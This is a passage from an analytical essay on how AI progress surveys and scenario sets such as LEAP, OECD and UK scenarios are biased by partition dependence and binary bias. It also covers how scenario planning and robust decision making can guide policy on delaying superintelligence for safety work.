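
Using the first LEAP averages as weights instead would raise both ends of the range by only about 0.7 percentage points. These calculations are illustrative, since they combine medians and averages from different groups. A safety measure that halved the risk but did harm equivalent to 2.5 percentage points would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5 per cent. Whether it is depends much more on the missing middle figure than on which survey supplies the weights.

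Outcomes also vary widely within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 per cent a year, but their typical 10th and 90th percentiles were 1 and 7 per cent. Their median without assuming any scenario was 2.5 per cent, well inside that range. According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. A planner who knew that progress would be rapid would therefore still know fairly little about the economy.

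### Other sets of scenarios

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses different categories. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and describes variations on each. According to a summary in The Northlines, a regional newspaper, if progress stalls, the most advanced AI in 2030 can do much the same as today's, though people keep finding new uses for it. LEAP has no scenario in which progress stalls, so someone who expects a complete halt has to choose "slow". The OECD says the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the risks of advanced AI, drew on its work.

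The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios into three groups by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Scenarios within a group differ in other ways, such as how far countries cooperate and how many jobs AI displaces. The government can therefore compare how a policy would fare under different politics at the same level of capability, which LEAP's three capability levels don't allow.

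None of these sets of categories is the correct one, but that doesn't matter if a set is used only as a list of things to think about. The number of categories becomes a problem when people have to assign probabilities to them.

### The pull towards equal shares

People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They found the bias in five studies, with both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts showed it too.

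In an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, the wording of a question changed the categories people used. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of one-half, while those asked which day will be hottest tend to think of seven and start from one-seventh. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They found the bias in most of the situations they tested, but Peer Community In, which reviewed the work, notes that the effects were weaker than in the originals.

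Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a reported probability as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share for each category. With n categories and a weight of w on the equal share,

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

Suppose a strategist believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extremely fast takeoff, and w is 0.3, a value invented for this example.

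| Categories listed | Equal share | Reported chance of extremely fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 17% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 13% |

A government that acts on any chance above 15 per cent would act if the survey had two or three categories, but not if it had five. How the categories divide the range also matters. Splitting only the slow end into more categories lowers the probability given to the fast end, and splitting only the fast end raises it.

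In Karger's survey, the public's answers are the closest to equal thirds and the superforecasters' are the furthest away. Partition dependence would predict this if the superforecasters knew more about the subject, but disagreement within a group can also make its average look evenly split. If half of a group is certain of slow progress and the other half is certain of rapid progress, the average is 50–50 even though nobody is undecided. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, so the averages alone cannot show how strong the bias is.

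### Two heaps of evidence

People also create categories when nobody supplies any. Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, found across six studies with 1,851 participants in total that people summarising graded evidence tend to sort it into two groups and compare their sizes.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes a study in which 605 people each read 17 claims about a single relationship, such as that between a medication and hunger. One claim might be that the medication made hunger twice as likely, another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated their overall impression. The researchers calculated an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, ignoring how strong each claim was. Participants' ratings were associated with this score and with the first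 claim they read. The same pattern appeared with bar charts, pie charts, restaurant prices and factory emissions.

The equivalent for takeoff would be to count the forecasters on each side of a line between slow and fast. Suppose four people expect takeoff to last 13 months and three expect it to last one month. If the line is at one year, the count is four to three for "slow", although the average forecast is under eight months. Fisher and Keil did not test AI strategists, who may be more careful with numbers they work on every day. But their results give reason to doubt that a reader shown a full range of forecasts will use all of it, and headlines about "fast" and "slow" camps make it easier to sort the forecasts into two groups.

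### Better questions

The simplest remedy is to ask for percentiles, so that respondents see no list of categories. LEAP has done this for AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

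Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent for those dates, so the overall median is in the late 2050s, several years later than the 2050 that might appear in a headline. A government can also split these answers at whatever date matters for its decision, which it cannot do with answers about "slow" and "rapid".

The percentile answers imply a much later arrival of AGI than the scenario answers do. LEAP's experts predicted that 22 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" for 2030, and the rapid scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human workers, sounds at least as demanding as the definition of AGI. Yet the median expert's chance of AGI doesn't reach 20 per cent until 2039. Partition dependence could explain part of the gap, but so could the looser test of "best match", the confusion between votes and probabilities, and the comparison of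 an average with a median. Percentile answers don't depend on the survey designer's choice of categories, though they have other errors, including the rough inputs that Hammond and Bickel studied.

If a survey has to use categories, its designers can give different lists to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. In the example above, the reported chance was 22 per cent with two categories and 13 per cent with five. The belief is the same in both, so

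0.22 − 0.13 = w × (1/2 − 1/5)

which gives w = 0.3, and removing the equal share recovers the original belief of 10 per cent. Clemen and Ulu suggest a related method for continuous quantities. Someone could ask for the chance of AGI before 2035 and then, separately, before 2045. Each question has two answers, so each report contains the same pull towards one-half, and subtracting one report from the other cancels it. What remains is the belief about the years in between, multiplied by 1 − w. All the intervals in the middle of the range shrink by the same proportion, so their relative sizes are right.

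Besides the three scenarios, LEAP asks experts where AI will rank on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. In spring 2026, the average expert gave a 24 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The scale thus divides the top of the range, which the scenarios leave as one category.

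An analyst with answers from only one list can still correct them by assuming a value for w. The economists' 14 per cent for rapid progress becomes 12 per cent if w is 0.1, 9 per cent if it is 0.2 and 6 per cent if it is 0.3. The correction also depends on the form of the model. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, assumes that people report something close to a hidden belief but prefer more evenly spread answers. In a simple version, the reported probabilities are proportional to the beliefs raised to a power below 1. If that power is 0.7, someone who believes an outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance would report 0.6 per cent in a list of three. They would report 10 per cent under Clemen and Ulu's formula with w at 0.3. The two models differ most for rare disasters, where an analyst would most want a reliable correction.

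Letting people answer with a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the lower and upper probabilities that untrained people gave also depended on the number of categories.

### Scenarios without probabilities

If probabilities are so sensitive to the question, policymakers could do without them, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a credible probability needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that AI extinction has neither. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can show that they are good at judging a kind of event that has never happened. They concluded that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and should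 prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own work supports them. According to the post criticising LEAP, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The change of format moved the median by a factor of 750,000, and answers this sensitive to format cannot support a policy that depends on whether the risk is 2 or 4 per cent.

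But a government still has to decide what to do, even if it discards the probability estimates. If a precaution loses 3 points of value whether or not progress is rapid, and prevents a loss of 30 points if it is, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of rapid progress is above 10 per cent. A government that adopts it acts as if the chance were above 10 per cent, and one that rejects it acts as if the chance were below. The economists' estimate of 14 per cent favours the precaution, but correcting it with w at 0.2 or more brings it below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a survey can't settle the matter. Their alternative works best for policies that have small downsides or are useful for several reasons, and a long delay to superintelligence doesn't meet either condition.

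Scenario planners have avoided probabilities for decades. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices, and the company's managers had thought about how to respond before the shock of 1973. Wack wanted to change what managers took for granted, and assigning probabilities would have encouraged them to plan only for the most likely scenario. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* likewise says that its scenarios are not predictions and are meant to help find a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly sorts expert opinion into three archetypes so that decision-makers can test a strategy against each without deciding which is most likely.

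Three cases are useful here because people can remember three stories, argue about them and notice when a plan doesn't cover one of them, which few would do with a probability curve. This works only if the stories include the conditions that would break the plan. A government also can't work out from them how much to spend on repairing a plan that fails in one of the three.

The choice of scenarios can leave out whole positions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the debate neglects a view between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they want governments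 to reform institutions and make society more resilient. A single scale from slow to rapid can't represent this combination of fast technical progress and slower change in the world. Karger's finding that experts disagree most about the effects of capable AI suggests that the pace of change in the world should have its own scenarios.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making addresses the same question as scenario planning, but uses hundreds or thousands of computed futures instead of a handful of stories. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst models a proposed plan under many combinations of assumptions and looks for the conditions that the failures have in common, which become the scenarios. The analyst then changes the plan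 to deal with those conditions and runs the model again.

We can illustrate the method with the choice between three and ten years of safety work. The example distribution assumed a median difficulty of two years, but nobody knows the median, so we can keep the same spread and vary the median to find where waiting ten years stops being better. Like the earlier calculation, this one is only an illustration.

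| Harm done by the extra seven years | Medians for which waiting ten years is better |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 months to 56 years |
| 20 points | 1.3 to 23 years |
| 30 points | 3.6 to 8.4 years |

If delay does 10 points of harm, people who disagree a hundredfold about the difficulty of alignment can still agree to wait. If it does 30 points, waiting makes sense only in a narrow range of difficulty, because three years is usually enough below that range and even ten years is usually too short above it. The government would then learn more from studying the harm done by delay than from another survey about difficulty. A planner who tried only medians of 0.2, 2 and 20 years, with a harm of 20 points, would find that waiting isn't worthwhile in the easiest case, but would miss that it also isn't worthwhile above 23 years and that the two-year case is close to the threshold.

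Finding the line this way requires no probabilities, but someone still has to judge which side of it the world is likely to be on. The line's position also depends on the model, which assumes that safety work either succeeds or fails and that its difficulty follows a lognormal distribution. Running more futures through the same model would not reveal an error in either assumption. For a harm of 10 points, though, the only judgement needed is whether the median lies between six months and 56 years, which is much easier than estimating the median.
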